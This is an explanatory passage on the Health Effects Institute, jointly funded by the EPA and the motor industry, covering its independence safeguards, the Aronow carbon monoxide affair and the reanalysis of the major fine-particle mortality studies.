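# Research bodies funded jointly by government and industry: the Health Effects Institute and its counterparts

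## Why would a regulator and an industry pay for the same research?

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a nonprofit organisation in Boston that pays scientists to study how air pollution affects people's health. Half of its core funding comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets limits on pollution, and half from the motor vehicle industry, which has to meet them, according to Heierbacher's *Health Effects Institute (United States)* (2010). HEI has paid for over 390 studies on four continents since its founding in 1980, according to its *About HEI*.

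HEI is the best-known arm's-length body, an organisation whose funders do not make its scientific decisions. Its funders, called sponsors, have a say in research priorities, but a firewall (a rule or a go-between) keeps them out of choosing, overseeing, reviewing or publishing the studies. EPA has its own scientists and a car company can hire some, so it is not obvious why either would agree to this. They did so because of how American air regulation uses health research and how badly the two sides got on in the 1970s.

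### From health studies to pollution limits

EPA limits air pollution in two main ways. National air quality standards cap the outdoor concentrations of six common pollutants, including ozone, carbon monoxide and particulate matter. Emission standards cap the pollution a new vehicle may emit. Under the U.S. Code's *Emission standards for new motor vehicles or new motor vehicle engines*, the head of EPA must set such standards for any vehicle pollutant that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Clean Air Act also requires EPA to review the national standards every five years against the current science. All of these limits remain open to revision. The Environmental Forum's *Rupturing the Air* (2025) recounts that in March 2025 EPA announced a list of air pollution standards for "reconsideration".

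Someone has to work out at what level a pollutant does harm. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Fight Against Air Pollution* describes the "challenge studies" that provided part of the answer in the 1970s. Researchers had volunteers with asthma, coronary artery disease and other conditions breathe ozone or carbon monoxide in a laboratory. The volunteers' lung capacity fell and their blood vessels narrowed at lower doses than expected, and EPA pushed for stricter standards.

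A laboratory experiment lasting a few hours cannot show the effects of breathing city air for thirty years, so regulators depend on epidemiology, the study of who falls ill or dies in large populations. Much of the later argument about air pollution concerns PM2.5, or fine particles, which are airborne particles no wider than 2.5 micrometres (about a thirtieth of the width of a human hair) and small enough to travel deep into the lungs. To measure their effect, epidemiologists usually compare places or people with more and less exposure. They report a relative risk, which is the rate of illness or death in the more exposed group divided by the rate in the less exposed group.

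Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 adults die each year in one city, and 1,120 do in another with dirtier air. The relative risk is 1,120 ÷ 1,000, or 1.12. That is small by medical standards, but everyone in the dirtier city breathes the air. If the air causes the difference, it kills 1,200 adults a year in a dirty city with a million of them.

Smoking, rather than air pollution, may explain the difference in death rates. Suppose that in both cities smokers die at a rate of 1,600 per 100,000 and non-smokers at 800, but that 25 per cent of adults smoke in the cleaner city and 40 per cent in the dirtier one. The cleaner city's death rate is then 0.75 × 800 + 0.25 × 1,600 = 1,000, and the dirtier city's is 0.60 × 800 + 0.40 × 1,600 = 1,120. Smoking accounts for the whole difference. Comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, the relative risk drops to 1, which means that the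 air has no effect.

Real studies seldom give such clean results, and the analyst must decide whether to count former smokers, how finely to grade heavy and light smoking, and whether to adjust for income or diet as well. Competent people choose differently, and with relative risks this close to 1 their choices can decide the result, so it matters who funds the study. The funding effect is the tendency of studies to reach results that suit whoever paid for them, and it does not require fraud. A sponsor can pick the question, favour a design unlikely to detect harm, or withhold an unwelcome report, and every study that is published may still be accurate within its limits.

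David Michaels, an epidemiologist who has served in two Democratic administrations, goes further in *Mercenary Science*, published by the AFT, an American teachers' union. He describes how the beryllium industry hired a "product defense" firm with a long record of work for tobacco companies to persuade the Department of Energy that the science was too uncertain for a stricter standard. He came to regard the manufacture of doubt as "standard operating procedure" for many makers of harmful products. Michaels opposed the industry in that dispute, so he is hardly a neutral witness. But regulators also have a stake in the results. An agency that has announced a limit has reason to welcome studies that support it, and companies readily make that complaint about government science.

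### The quarrel of the 1970s

By the time Congress took up car exhaust again in 1977, each side had reason to be suspicious. The Justice Department had sued the four big American car makers and their trade association in the "smog conspiracy" case. According to The Pop History Dig, the suit alleged that from 1953 to 1969 the companies had agreed not to compete on pollution controls, so that none would introduce a device without the others' consent. Money was at stake as well as reputation. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Panel in House Sets Compromise On Car Exhaust* that a House subcommittee had voted 12 to 3, during Gerald Ford's presidency, to delay the final tailpipe limits until the 1980 model year, which was less relief than the administration and the car makers wanted.

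EPA could not safely rely on its own research. *Federal Programs for Research on the Effects of Air Pollutants*, a 1970s report by Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), opens with the finding that the agency lacked the staff, money and facilities to build a sound information base for its air standards. Lee (2013), a history of EPA's research office, describes a controversy over the agency's attempts to correlate measured air pollution with health, and an internal argument about how far government was responsible for introducing catalytic converters and dealing with their possible side effects.

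The evidence behind a national standard could be thin, as it was for carbon monoxide. EPA set its limit in 1971 based on a study suggesting that low doses affected the central nervous system, but the study's reliability was later questioned, according to GAO's *Status of EPA's Air Quality Standards for Carbon Monoxide* (1984). The agency kept the limit because a researcher at the Veterans Administration had found harm in people with certain heart conditions. It then learned that the Food and Drug Administration had investigated that researcher, according to GAO's *EPA's Development of the Carbon Monoxide Standards* (1984). These problems didn't prove the limit wrong, but they would have made it easier for a company to attack.

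Congress had already sought neutral advice on car emissions. The Clean Air Act required EPA to arrange for the National Academy of Sciences, a body of eminent scientists that advises the government, to study whether manufacturers could meet the emission limits. In 1973 a Senate subcommittee asked the Academy for "an objective evaluation and review" of the health data on car emissions, according to the Congressional Record. But such a review can only weigh existing studies, and for many substances in car exhaust the studies that mattered had not been done.

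### The 1977 law and the founding of HEI

A device that removes one pollutant from vehicle exhaust may create another. Congress addressed this problem when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. For vehicles made after model year 1978, section 202(a)(4) bars any emission control device that would "cause or contribute to an unreasonable risk to public health, welfare, or safety". In judging the risk, the EPA Administrator must consider whether the device raises or lowers emissions of "any unregulated pollutants", meaning substances for which no limit yet exists.

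A companion section of the U.S. Code puts the burden of proof on manufacturers. EPA may certify a vehicle only if the manufacturer has established "to the satisfaction of the Administrator" that its devices meet section 202(a)(4). So the companies now had to account for the health effects of substances that few people had studied, and convince an agency that did not trust them.

In his 2022 talk at the National Academies, *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Dan Greenbaum, then HEI's president, recalled that relations between EPA and the industry had been poor. He said the new duty to test led to "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance anyone's understanding. A company would gain little by paying for more studies if the EPA Administrator did not believe them. EPA could reject a device, but it would have to defend the decision with a research programme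 that Congress's auditors had called inadequate.

In 1978 and 1979 the EPA Administrator negotiated with the chief executives of the car companies. By Greenbaum's account, they began with the idea that there must be a better way to produce science both could trust. The negotiations led to HEI, which EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018) says the agency and the industry chartered together in 1980. Its charter, which Watson quotes in *Project History and Organization* (1988), directed it to conduct, support and evaluate "research and testing" on the health effects of vehicle emissions, almost the same task that the 1977 law had given the manufacturers.

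The directors had to be acceptable to both sponsors. The Health Effects Institute's *Board of Directors* lists three founding directors. Archibald Cox was a Harvard law professor whom most Americans knew as the first Watergate special prosecutor, dismissed on President Nixon's orders. William O. Baker had run Bell Laboratories, and Donald Kennedy, a biologist, had headed the Food and Drug Administration before becoming president of Stanford. None came from EPA or a car maker. The board appoints HEI's scientific committees without asking the sponsors.

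### What each side gains and gives up

The most obvious benefit to EPA is financial. A GAO review of the institute, *Air Quality Standards* (1986), found that EPA and 24 car and engine manufacturers shared the cost, so the agency got two dollars' worth of research for each federal dollar. The larger benefit is that the industry will find it awkward to reject the results, because it helped pay for the research and accepted the board that oversaw it.

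In exchange, EPA loses the power to order the study it wants when it wants it. By June 1986 HEI had started 49 projects, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and completed four of them. EPA rated at least 44 per cent of the research as highly relevant to its current regulatory and policy questions. That share could be seen as high or low, but an agency running its own programme would presumably aim higher. GAO recommended more open dialogue between EPA and HEI so that both would consider more of the projects relevant.

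The manufacturers gain evidence that EPA cannot dismiss as company science. They also split the cost of answering questions that no single firm has much reason to answer alone, since the toxicity of exhaust is much the same whoever built the engine. An industry-only group could have split the cost too, but after the smog conspiracy suit it would have had trouble convincing people of its findings.

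The companies give up control over unfavourable results. HEI publishes all its results, positive and negative, and the investigators are free to publish in journals as well. A manufacturer may therefore help pay for the study that justifies the next limit on its own products. HEI also takes no positions on policy, so neither sponsor gains its support in the political dispute that follows. Greenbaum said the board's reason was that once the institute had backed a policy, people could read any later finding as a defence of it.

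A sceptic would say that industry also gains time, because research is slow and a company facing an expensive rule profits from each year the regulator waits for results. The worry has some basis. In a separate report on the national standards, also called *Air Quality Standards*, GAO found that EPA sometimes delayed decisions until further research was complete, and that the new results could then set off another round of reviews and comments. GAO thought it hard to blame an agency for wanting the latest evidence. Distrusted science also causes delays, because each side can contest the other's findings. Joint research causes delay mainly where EPA already had enough evidence to act.

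In 1986, GAO reported that officials at both EPA and in the industry considered HEI's work credible, objective and of high quality, and GAO saw no reason to stop the funding. But HEI had finished only four projects, so the officials can have been judging little more than its set-up and its people. A harder test of the arrangement would come when a large study went clearly against one of the sponsors.

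### Cox's case for copying the model

Cox thought the idea could work beyond HEI. In 1993, while serving on HEI's board, he spoke in Denver to the National Academy of Arbitrators, an association of people who settle disputes between employers and unions. In his lecture, *Distinguished Speaker Building Bridges*, he argued that government needs new processes for cooperating with the organisations and individuals whose activities it directly affects, and he proposed HEI as a model for them.

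Cox took his precedent from his audience's own field. According to the preface to the National Academy of Arbitrators' *Arbitration 1993* (1994), his example was the panels of the War Labor Board, which handled labour disputes during the Second World War and included members from employers, unions and the public. He then discussed coalitions of public and private bodies in other fields, and his experience at HEI of resolving scientific disagreements.

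The comparison with the wartime panels holds up to a point. Employers and unions will often accept a ruling they dislike if they helped choose the people who made it, and HEI applies the same principle by requiring the EPA Administrator and the core industry sponsors to agree on the board. But the wartime panels included the rival parties, who could bargain, while HEI excludes its sponsors from deliberations once they have said which questions matter to them. A panel can settle a wage claim by splitting the difference, leaving both sides partly satisfied, but if one side believes a relative risk is 1.12 and the other believes it is 1, nobody should favor 1.06 just because it is a fair compromise.

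### Four ways to arrange it

Governments, companies and courts have used several designs, including HEI's, to get science that opposing sides might both accept. The designs differ mainly in who can force the parties to take part and who picks the scientists.

In a pooled fund, several sponsors pay voluntarily into one body, which decides how to spend the money. HEI is a pooled fund, and as with any voluntary fund, a sponsor could stop paying.

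A compulsory levy is a payment that every firm in an industry must make by law, often in proportion to its sales or output, and the money can fund research. No firm can avoid its share by declining to join, but the statute still has to specify whether the industry, the government or somebody else controls the spending.

A court-appointed panel is a group of neutral experts whom a judge names to advise on disputed science in a lawsuit. In the United States, judges appoint these experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A judge can appoint them even if a party objects, and they usually assess existing studies instead of running new ones.

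A settlement panel also comes out of a lawsuit, but the two sides choose the experts together and write the terms into the settlement. The settlement can commit both sides in advance to accept the panel's answer.

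## How does HEI keep sponsors out of its scientific decisions?

A sponsor could influence a research programme by getting its own people onto the committee that awards the grants, steering money to a scientist whose views it already knows, pressuring that scientist during the work, or withholding the report. HEI has rules against all of these. The current rules, set out in the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), cover a study from the appointment of the people who choose it to the release of its data.

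### Who sits on the board and the committees

EPA and the industry must agree on HEI's directors, so neither side can fill the board with its allies. No director may be affiliated with a sponsor, which keeps the two sides from dividing the seats between EPA representatives and car makers' representatives, who might then bargain over the science. The sponsors could still agree on directors who are unlikely to challenge either of them, and it is hard to see what rule would prevent that.

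The board alone appoints the members of HEI's two scientific committees, so sponsors cannot place a sympathetic scientist on either one. The Research Committee chooses which studies to fund and oversees them, and the Review Committee judges the results.

People who work for a sponsor may not serve on either committee, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies*. Other candidates declare their professional ties and financial interests on a two-part form, much as the National Academies require, and the board decides whether it can manage any conflict. A professor who once advised a car company could therefore in principle join, if the board knew about the work and judged it harmless.

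### Choosing the questions and the scientists

Sponsors have the most influence when HEI chooses which questions to study. Before settling the 2025–2030 plan, HEI spent more than a year consulting sponsors, other officials and companies, non-governmental organisations and researchers. Sponsors also comment on drafts of HEI's calls for applications from scientists. The Research Committee makes the final choice of priorities, so a sponsor cannot simply veto a question whose answer it fears. But sponsors renew their funding every five years on the basis of the plan, which must give their comments some extra weight. EPA's grant for 2020 to 2025 was $25 million, according to EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*.

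Sponsors have no further role once a call for applications goes out. They may not apply for the money or help decide who gets it. Outside experts score the applications, and the Research Committee then compares the best ones on scientific merit, fit with the call and contribution to the wider programme. Outside experts may not assess a proposal from anyone they have worked with in the past three years. Committee members with a conflict of interest leave the room during the discussion and do not vote.

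Researchers compete for HEI's funding, so a sponsor cannot simply hire a scientist known for giving convenient answers. The winners must tell HEI about payments above $3,000 in the previous 36 months from organisations with an interest in the field. HEI does not disqualify people for such payments, and in a small field it might struggle to find enough experienced researchers if it did.

The Research Committee submits its choices to the board for approval. HEI expects the board to defer to the committee on the science but to examine how it reached its decision, including how it handled conflicts of interest. A sponsor that disliked a proposed study would therefore gain little by complaining to the directors unless it could point to a fault in the procedure.

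### Checking the work while it is under way

Even after a fair competition, a researcher might change the method when early results look awkward, or drop a group of patients who don't fit the pattern. HEI requires each team to write a plan for how it will collect, process and analyse its data, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the study. The team cannot start collecting data until HEI has approved the plan, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Quality Assurance*. The Research Committee then reads progress reports and can compare the team's work with the plan.

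HEI also sends outside auditors to studies that involve human subjects or that regulators are likely to use. The auditors usually visit at the end of the first year or during the second. They watch the staff at work, interview them and follow the data from the original records to the computer output. When the final report arrives, they check that its figures match the data and that its conclusions fit the results. Their signed statement appears in the published report. The auditors report to HEI's Director of Science, so neither the researchers nor the sponsors can soften their findings.

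An audit mainly guards against careless or altered data. The auditors do not focus on whether the researchers chose a good design, and privacy rules sometimes keep them from seeing the raw records. When a study relies on existing administrative databases, HEI may skip the midway visit and audit only the final report. Readers see the auditors' statement, but HEI keeps the full reports confidential.

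Site visits are a small exception to the separation between HEI's sponsors and its research. HEI normally sends independent experts to inspect a laboratory or review progress, but it may send a sponsor's employee when that person has the most suitable expertise. An engineer at a truck maker, for example, may well know more about running a test engine than any available professor. The employee has no vote on the study's future, but still visits the laboratory before the results are known.

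### Why a separate committee judges the results

When the researchers submit their final report, the Research Committee's involvement ends and the Review Committee, whose members had no part in choosing or overseeing the study, takes over. HEI explains in *HEI's Research and Review Processes* that this separation allows it both to guide research and to provide credible peer review of that research.

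People who chose a study, advised on it for several years and defended its cost have reason to think well of it. They may even have suggested the method that now needs criticism. So the separation mainly guards against HEI's attachment to its own projects. It also offers some protection against sponsors, because even if a sponsor had influenced the choice of a study, a committee with no stake in that choice would still review the study.

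The Review Committee first gets comments on the report from outside specialists. It then asks the researchers for revisions, approves the revised report and writes a commentary on the study's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to regulation. HEI publishes the commentary with the report, along with a short statement for non-scientists, so readers can easily tell when a company or agency quotes the headline result without the caveats.

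The two committees are less separate than two organisations would be. The same board appoints both, and HEI's scientific staff work with both and help the Review Committee write its commentaries. HEI may also ask people linked to its sponsors who have unique expertise to comment on its Special Reports, which mostly survey existing research. That exception matters because a survey of a whole field can matter more to a regulator than any single study.

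### Publishing everything and taking no side

HEI publishes every result, so a sponsor cannot suppress a study, whether or not it found harm. A researcher can suppress results more subtly by running ten analyses and reporting only the two that worked. In his 2022 talk, Greenbaum said that HEI's investigators must submit a report of all the analyses they performed.

The rules on data let outsiders check the report for themselves. The Health Effects Institute's *Data Access Policy* (2025) requires researchers to share the data and code that others need to repeat the analysis, as soon as reasonably possible after HEI publishes the report, and to keep the data for at least five years. If an analyst has skewed a result through a choice the report barely mentions, the side that dislikes the result can repeat the analysis and find out.

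Access to data is a weaker protection in studies of people's health, because researchers cannot release information that identifies a participant. When they have used another organisation's confidential data, a critic has to ask that organisation for access. Each report must list any data that are unavailable and explain why. HEI also asks anyone who reanalyses the data to show the original researchers the findings before publishing them, which gives the researchers time to reply but no power to stop publication.

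HEI's refusal to take policy positions removes one more target for pressure, since it leaves sponsors with no endorsement to lobby for.

### The Aronow affair

An early HEI study of carbon monoxide and heart disease shows how the arrangement worked when both sponsors had a stake in the answer. Carbon monoxide, a gas in vehicle exhaust, binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It binds more than 200 times as strongly as oxygen does, forming carboxyhaemoglobin, which cannot carry oxygen. Scientists measure a person's dose by the percentage of haemoglobin in this form.

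Most healthy people can make up for a small loss of oxygen. People with narrowed coronary arteries are less able to, and many have angina, chest pain that starts when the heart muscle gets too little oxygen during exertion. If a little carbon monoxide makes the pain start sooner, EPA has a reason to set a strict limit.

Wilbert Aronow, a cardiologist and Veterans Administration researcher in Long Beach, California, reported this effect in a series of studies in the 1970s. His findings had persuaded EPA to keep its 1971 limits. In August 1980 EPA proposed to tighten the one-hour limit for carbon monoxide from 35 to 25 parts per million (ppm) and leave the eight-hour limit at 9 ppm. According to GAO, seven of the eight key studies behind the proposal were Aronow's.

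Other physicians had already criticised his small samples and his reliance on patients to say when the pain began. When he reported harm at a carboxyhaemoglobin level of only 2 per cent, industry officials and some state and local agencies urged EPA to have the study repeated before relying on it. EPA did not have it repeated, because of his reputation as a cardiologist.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had meanwhile inspected some of Aronow's drug research in 1979. It found conflicting data, patients who should not have been in the studies, and records that may have been falsified. The Veterans Administration inspected his work in 1980 and told him to stop all research. It did not tell EPA, which was then negotiating to have him do more research. The FDA wrote to EPA in July 1982, but the officials responsible for the carbon monoxide limits said they never received the letter. They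 learned of the investigation from The Washington Post in March 1983, when they were about to issue the new limits.

EPA quickly assembled an expert committee under Steven Horvath of the University of California, Santa Barbara, to examine the carbon monoxide studies. By then Aronow had thrown out all the supporting records except the heart tracings from the 2 per cent study. The committee learned that he had kept no log books and had no calibration data for his instruments. It also doubted that the patients and staff had not known who was breathing carbon monoxide.

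The committee could not determine whether anyone had falsified data. It advised EPA not to rely on the studies and recommended that independent groups do similar research. Aronow replied that his results were accurate and that he had discarded the records for lack of storage space. EPA concluded in its *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Carbon Monoxide* (1985) that he had disputed the main criticisms without effectively refuting them.

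### The multicentre study

In July 1983 EPA wrote to HEI asking for an independent study of angina patients with carboxyhaemoglobin levels between 2 and 4 per cent. HEI's rules allow a sponsor to choose the question, as EPA did here. EPA had a stake in the answer because it had proposed limits based on an effect that it could no longer be sure existed.

HEI contracted with three laboratories in different parts of the country to follow the same procedure. An odd instrument or an unusual group of patients in one city would then be less likely to distort the overall result.

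The researchers recruited 63 men aged 41 to 75 with coronary artery disease. EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Carbon Monoxide* (1994) describes the entry tests as unusually careful. Each man had to have stable angina that exercise reliably brought on, and firm evidence of heart disease, such as a previous heart attack.

Allred, Bleecker and colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 1989, in *Short-Term Effects of Carbon Monoxide Exposure on the Exercise Performance of Subjects*. On each test day a man walked on a treadmill until his symptoms stopped him, rested, breathed either room air or air with added carbon monoxide for 50 to 70 minutes, and then walked again. The added concentration was 117 ppm on one day and 253 ppm on another. Both were far above the legal limits because, according to HEI's full report, *Acute Effects of Carbon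 Monoxide Exposure on Individuals with Coronary Artery Disease* (1989), the aim was to raise carboxyhaemoglobin to about 2 or 4 per cent within a short session.

The researchers assigned the order of the exposures at random, and neither the men nor the staff knew which air the men were breathing. These precautions mattered because EPA, one of HEI's sponsors, had requested the study. They prevented any researcher who wanted to please EPA from knowing which walks to cut short.

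During the second walk, the team timed the start of chest pain, which depends on the patient's own report. They also timed a set change in the electrocardiogram, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, that indicates a shortage of oxygen in the heart muscle. This second measure addressed the old complaint about relying on what patients said they felt.

| Carbon monoxide in the air | Carboxyhaemoglobin after exposure | Time to the change in the heart tracing | Time to chest pain |
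|---|---|---|---|
| 117 ppm | 2.0% | 5.1% shorter (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.7) | 4.2% shorter (0.7 to 7.9) |
| 253 ppm | 3.9% | 12.1% shorter (9.0 to 15.3) | 7.1% shorter (3.1 to 10.9) |

All four reductions are relative to room air, which left the men with a carboxyhaemoglobin level of 0.6 per cent. A man whose tracing would normally change after ten minutes on the treadmill would reach that point about 31 seconds sooner after the lower dose and 73 seconds sooner after the higher one. The effect was modest, but it grew with the dose on both measures, as one would expect if carbon monoxide was the cause. The lower dose's effect on chest pain was the weakest of the four results, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty.

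In *Carbon monoxide and myocardial ischemia*, an exchange of letters with Allred, Chaitman and colleagues, a critic called the conclusion "highly misleading" unless explained further, because the carboxyhaemoglobin levels in men breathing room air looked too low. If the instruments read low throughout, the harm would begin at a somewhat higher level than the paper reported, but there would still be harm, because the researchers compared each man with himself. The room-air readings were also close to what EPA gives as normal for people who have not breathed extra carbon monoxide.

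The method of measurement did matter in practice, however. The older optical instrument used in most earlier studies gave readings of 2.7 and 4.7 per cent where the newer method gave 2.0 and 3.9, so anyone comparing the HEI results with older work had to use the same scale for both.

Smaller studies from the same years had less consistent results. One tested 30 patients at an optical reading of 4.1 per cent and found no statistically significant difference for the group as a whole, though three patients had angina only on the days they breathed carbon monoxide. Another tested 26 men at 3.0 per cent and found, after the researchers excluded two with inconsistent medical records, that angina came on about 6 per cent sooner. EPA gave the HEI study particular weight because it had more patients, used several laboratories, two doses and both methods of measuring blood, and recorded an objective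 sign of strain on the heart.

HEI was closer to this study than a funder usually is. The record of a 1991 journal article on the experiment, *Effects of carbon monoxide on myocardial ischemia*, lists HEI among the authors' institutions, next to Harvard, Johns Hopkins and others. Review by people outside the project is especially valuable when the funder's name is on the results.

### Which sponsor did the answer suit?

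The finding helped EPA, which had lost most of the evidence for its position. The industry had asked for someone to repeat Aronow's work. The new study, which car makers had helped pay for, was larger and better than his and showed harm at about the level he had reported. It did not vindicate his records, which nobody could check any longer, but EPA no longer needed them.

The manufacturers did better on the limits themselves. HEI had hoped to have peer-reviewed results by autumn 1985, but the journal article appeared four years later. In September 1985 EPA kept the limits at 9 and 35 ppm, dropped the stricter one-hour limit it had proposed, and said it would reconsider if the studies in progress warranted it. In August 1994, when it had the HEI results, EPA kept the same limits. Its outside scientific advisers agreed that the evidence supported a standard close to the existing one.

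The case is therefore good evidence that industry funding did not lead HEI to a reassuring answer. It is weaker evidence that HEI can resist pressure from EPA, because the agency asked for the study and got a result it could use. The blinded design and the heart tracings make it unlikely that EPA's wishes affected the outcome, but a finding of no harm would have been a harder test of HEI's independence from the agency.

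The table shows where HEI's current rules give sponsors a say.

| Step | Do sponsors have a say? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the board | Yes. The EPA Administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the directors |
| Appointing the two committees | No |
| Writing the five-year plan | They comment, and the Research Committee sets the final priorities |
| Drafting a call for applications | They may comment |
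| Selecting studies | No |
| Overseeing studies | No, but HEI may use a sponsor's employee as an expert on a site visit |
| Auditing studies | No |
| Reviewing a study and writing the commentary | No |
| Reviewing a Special Report | HEI may ask people linked to sponsors for outside comments |
| Publishing results and releasing data | No |
| Advising HEI on new vehicle technologies and fuels | Yes. Sponsors' employees may sit on the advisory committee, which has no role in choosing or judging studies |
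| Renewing the funding | Yes, every five years |

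## Did HEI settle the dispute over fine particles?

HEI settled part of the dispute. In the 1990s two American studies linked long-term exposure to fine particles (PM2.5) with early death, and EPA relied on them when it set a new limit. Critics doubted the studies and demanded the data. HEI arranged for independent researchers to reanalyze the original data, and reported in 2000 that the results held up. Opponents of the limit no longer base their case in court on errors in those studies. They still dispute how strict the limit should be and how EPA may change it, and in 2026 they asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

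### Two studies and a demand for the data

Douglas Dockery of Harvard and his colleagues published the Six Cities study in 1993. They had followed 8,111 adults in the north-east and Midwest for 14 to 16 years, starting in the mid-1970s. The death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. Average fine particle levels in those two cities differed by 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³).

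Thousands of people took part, but the study assigned everyone in a city the same pollution figure, so it was in effect comparing only six places. Any other difference between the dirtiest city and the rest could have distorted the comparison. In 1995, C. Arden Pope and his colleagues published a much larger study, using records that the American Cancer Society had collected on 552,138 adults in 154 cities between 1982 and 1989. They had fine particle measurements for 50 of the cities, and found a relative risk of 1.17 for a difference of 24.5 µg/m³.

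Critics suspected that the researchers had not fully allowed for smoking or lack of exercise. Others objected that the pollution measurements covered only one to nine years, too few to show what people had breathed over a lifetime. Both teams had acknowledged in print that they could not rule out unmeasured factors with certainty.

The objections became urgent in 1997, when EPA used the two studies to support its first national standard for fine particles. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) recounts that industry representatives, members of Congress and other scientists pressed EPA for the original data, and EPA pressed Harvard and the Cancer Society. Some argued that data gathered with federal money should be public. But the researchers had promised confidentiality to the people whose health and habits the files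 described. Keeping the files private would have honored that promise but made the researchers look as if they had something to hide.

In April 1997 James Ware, a dean at the Harvard School of Public Health who had co-written the Six Cities study, wrote to Greenbaum asking HEI to reanalyse it and offering full access to the data. The Cancer Society later asked HEI to include its study too. The people whose work was in doubt therefore chose the institution that would check it, which a critic might have held against the result, but they did not choose the analysts.

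### Who chose the analysts, and how they got the data

HEI's board appointed a nine-member Expert Panel to pick the analysts and oversee them. The panel's chairman, Arthur Upton, had directed the National Cancer Institute. The board ruled out anyone who had been affiliated with either study, but it did not automatically exclude people who had spoken publicly about EPA's standard. Two of the members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence on particles, which made it harder to dismiss the panel as friends of the original researchers.

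Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied. The panel looked at their technical experience, then at their conflicts of interest. It considered whether applicants had done research meant to advance a position on the standard, worked closely with the original researchers, or helped write EPA's review of the science. It recommended a group from Canadian universities under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and HEI's board approved the choice in November 1997.

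HEI sought the views of its sponsors and other interested parties. It held a workshop for 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, to collect questions that a reanalysis should answer. An advisory board of experts from industry, government, universities and non-governmental organisations commented on the plan and on early progress. An industry scientist with a rival explanation therefore had a chance to get it tested, but no control over the test.

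In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on the data. The original researchers kept ownership, and Krewski's team had to work in a secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies at the end. HEI and the team could not knowingly pass the original records to anyone else without the researchers' written consent. The critics could therefore read every method and result in the final report, but they couldn't analyze the original records themselves.

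### What the reanalysis found

A separate group of auditors checked a sample of the original records. They found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included certain subjects, but correcting these did not materially change the findings. They could not audit the Cancer Society study's air quality data, so Krewski's team built a new set from historical records. It gave essentially the same results.

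The team then repeated the original calculations with the same data and methods.

| Study | Adults followed | Difference in fine particles | Original relative risk | Reanalysed relative risk | Reanalysed relative risk per 10 µg/m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 8,111 | 18.6 µg/m³ | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| American Cancer Society | 552,138 | 24.5 µg/m³ | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.07 |

The last column puts the two studies' results on one scale, assuming that each extra microgram multiplies the death rate by the same factor. On that scale, the Six Cities effect is twice as large as the Cancer Society effect. The reanalysed figures closely match the originals, which rules out bad arithmetic but doesn't show which study is closer to the truth or whether pollution caused the deaths.

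The second part of the project tested other possible explanations for the findings. Krewski's team added information that the original researchers had collected but left out of their published analyses, such as physical activity, lung function and marital status. None of it materially changed the findings. The team also tested many characteristics of the cities themselves, including income, maximum temperature, hospital beds and water hardness. Most made little difference, which weakened the argument that the original researchers had overlooked some ordinary difference between clean and dirty cities.

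Some of the tests did weaken the results. In the Six Cities study, the association dropped substantially when the team allowed for the general fall in pollution over the years, although it remained statistically significant. In the Cancer Society data, the association with fine particles shrank but did not disappear when the team allowed for the tendency of nearby cities to have similar air and similar death rates. Two such cities provide less independent evidence than two distant ones.

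The reanalysis also found that fine particles had a stronger association with death among people who had not finished high school than among those who had. Education probably stands in for income, type of work, medical care or the part of the city where a person lives, any of which could affect how much pollution someone breathes or how well they withstand it.

The most awkward finding for EPA concerned sulphur dioxide. The gas comes largely from burning coal and oil, and some of it turns into sulphate particles in the air, so cities with high levels of it often have high levels of fine particles too. When Krewski's team included sulphur dioxide in its models, the association between fine particles and death weakened. The gas's own association with death persisted after the team adjusted for particles. If sulphur dioxide, or another pollutant for which it was a marker, caused some of the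 harm, the original studies had overestimated the harm from fine particles.

HEI's reviewers warned that the geographical adjustment might have reduced the estimated effect of pollutants that spread over whole regions, such as fine particles, too much compared with that of more local ones, such as sulphur dioxide. They agreed with Krewski's team that more than one component of city air might be raising the death rate. They also wrote that no single epidemiological study could establish that air pollution causes deaths.

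In its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the Health Effects Institute marks the 25th anniversary of the project's report by recalling that it confirmed the original findings and protected participants' privacy. Both are true, but the summary leaves out sulphur dioxide, which matters for judging how far the evidence supported a limit on fine particles in particular.

With HEI's support, Krewski and his colleagues later extended the Cancer Society analysis to cover 18 years of deaths, from 1982 to 2000. According to DieselNet, the analysis using pollution data from around 2000 covered about 500,000 people in 116 cities. The longer period gave the researchers many more deaths to study, and they examined heart disease and lung cancer separately.

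### The software error in the study of daily deaths

Researchers can also compare different days in the same city. The population and its smoking habits barely change from one day to the next, so smoking can hardly explain why more people die on days with more pollution. Weather and season can explain it, because heat waves and winter infections kill people and air pollution also changes with the weather.

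HEI funded the largest American study of this kind, the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study (NMMAPS), led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University. It covered 90 of the country's largest cities. The researchers used PM10, meaning all particles up to 10 micrometres wide, including fine ones. They estimated that deaths rose by 0.41 per cent for each 10 µg/m³ increase in PM10.

In 2002 the researchers discovered that their software had inflated the estimate. They had used a program that fits smooth curves to separate the effect of pollution from the effects of weather and season. The program starts with a guess and refines it repeatedly, stopping when the next improvement is smaller than a preset threshold. The default threshold works well enough for large effects, but it was too large for an effect of a fraction of one per cent, so the program stopped before it had finished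 separating the effects.

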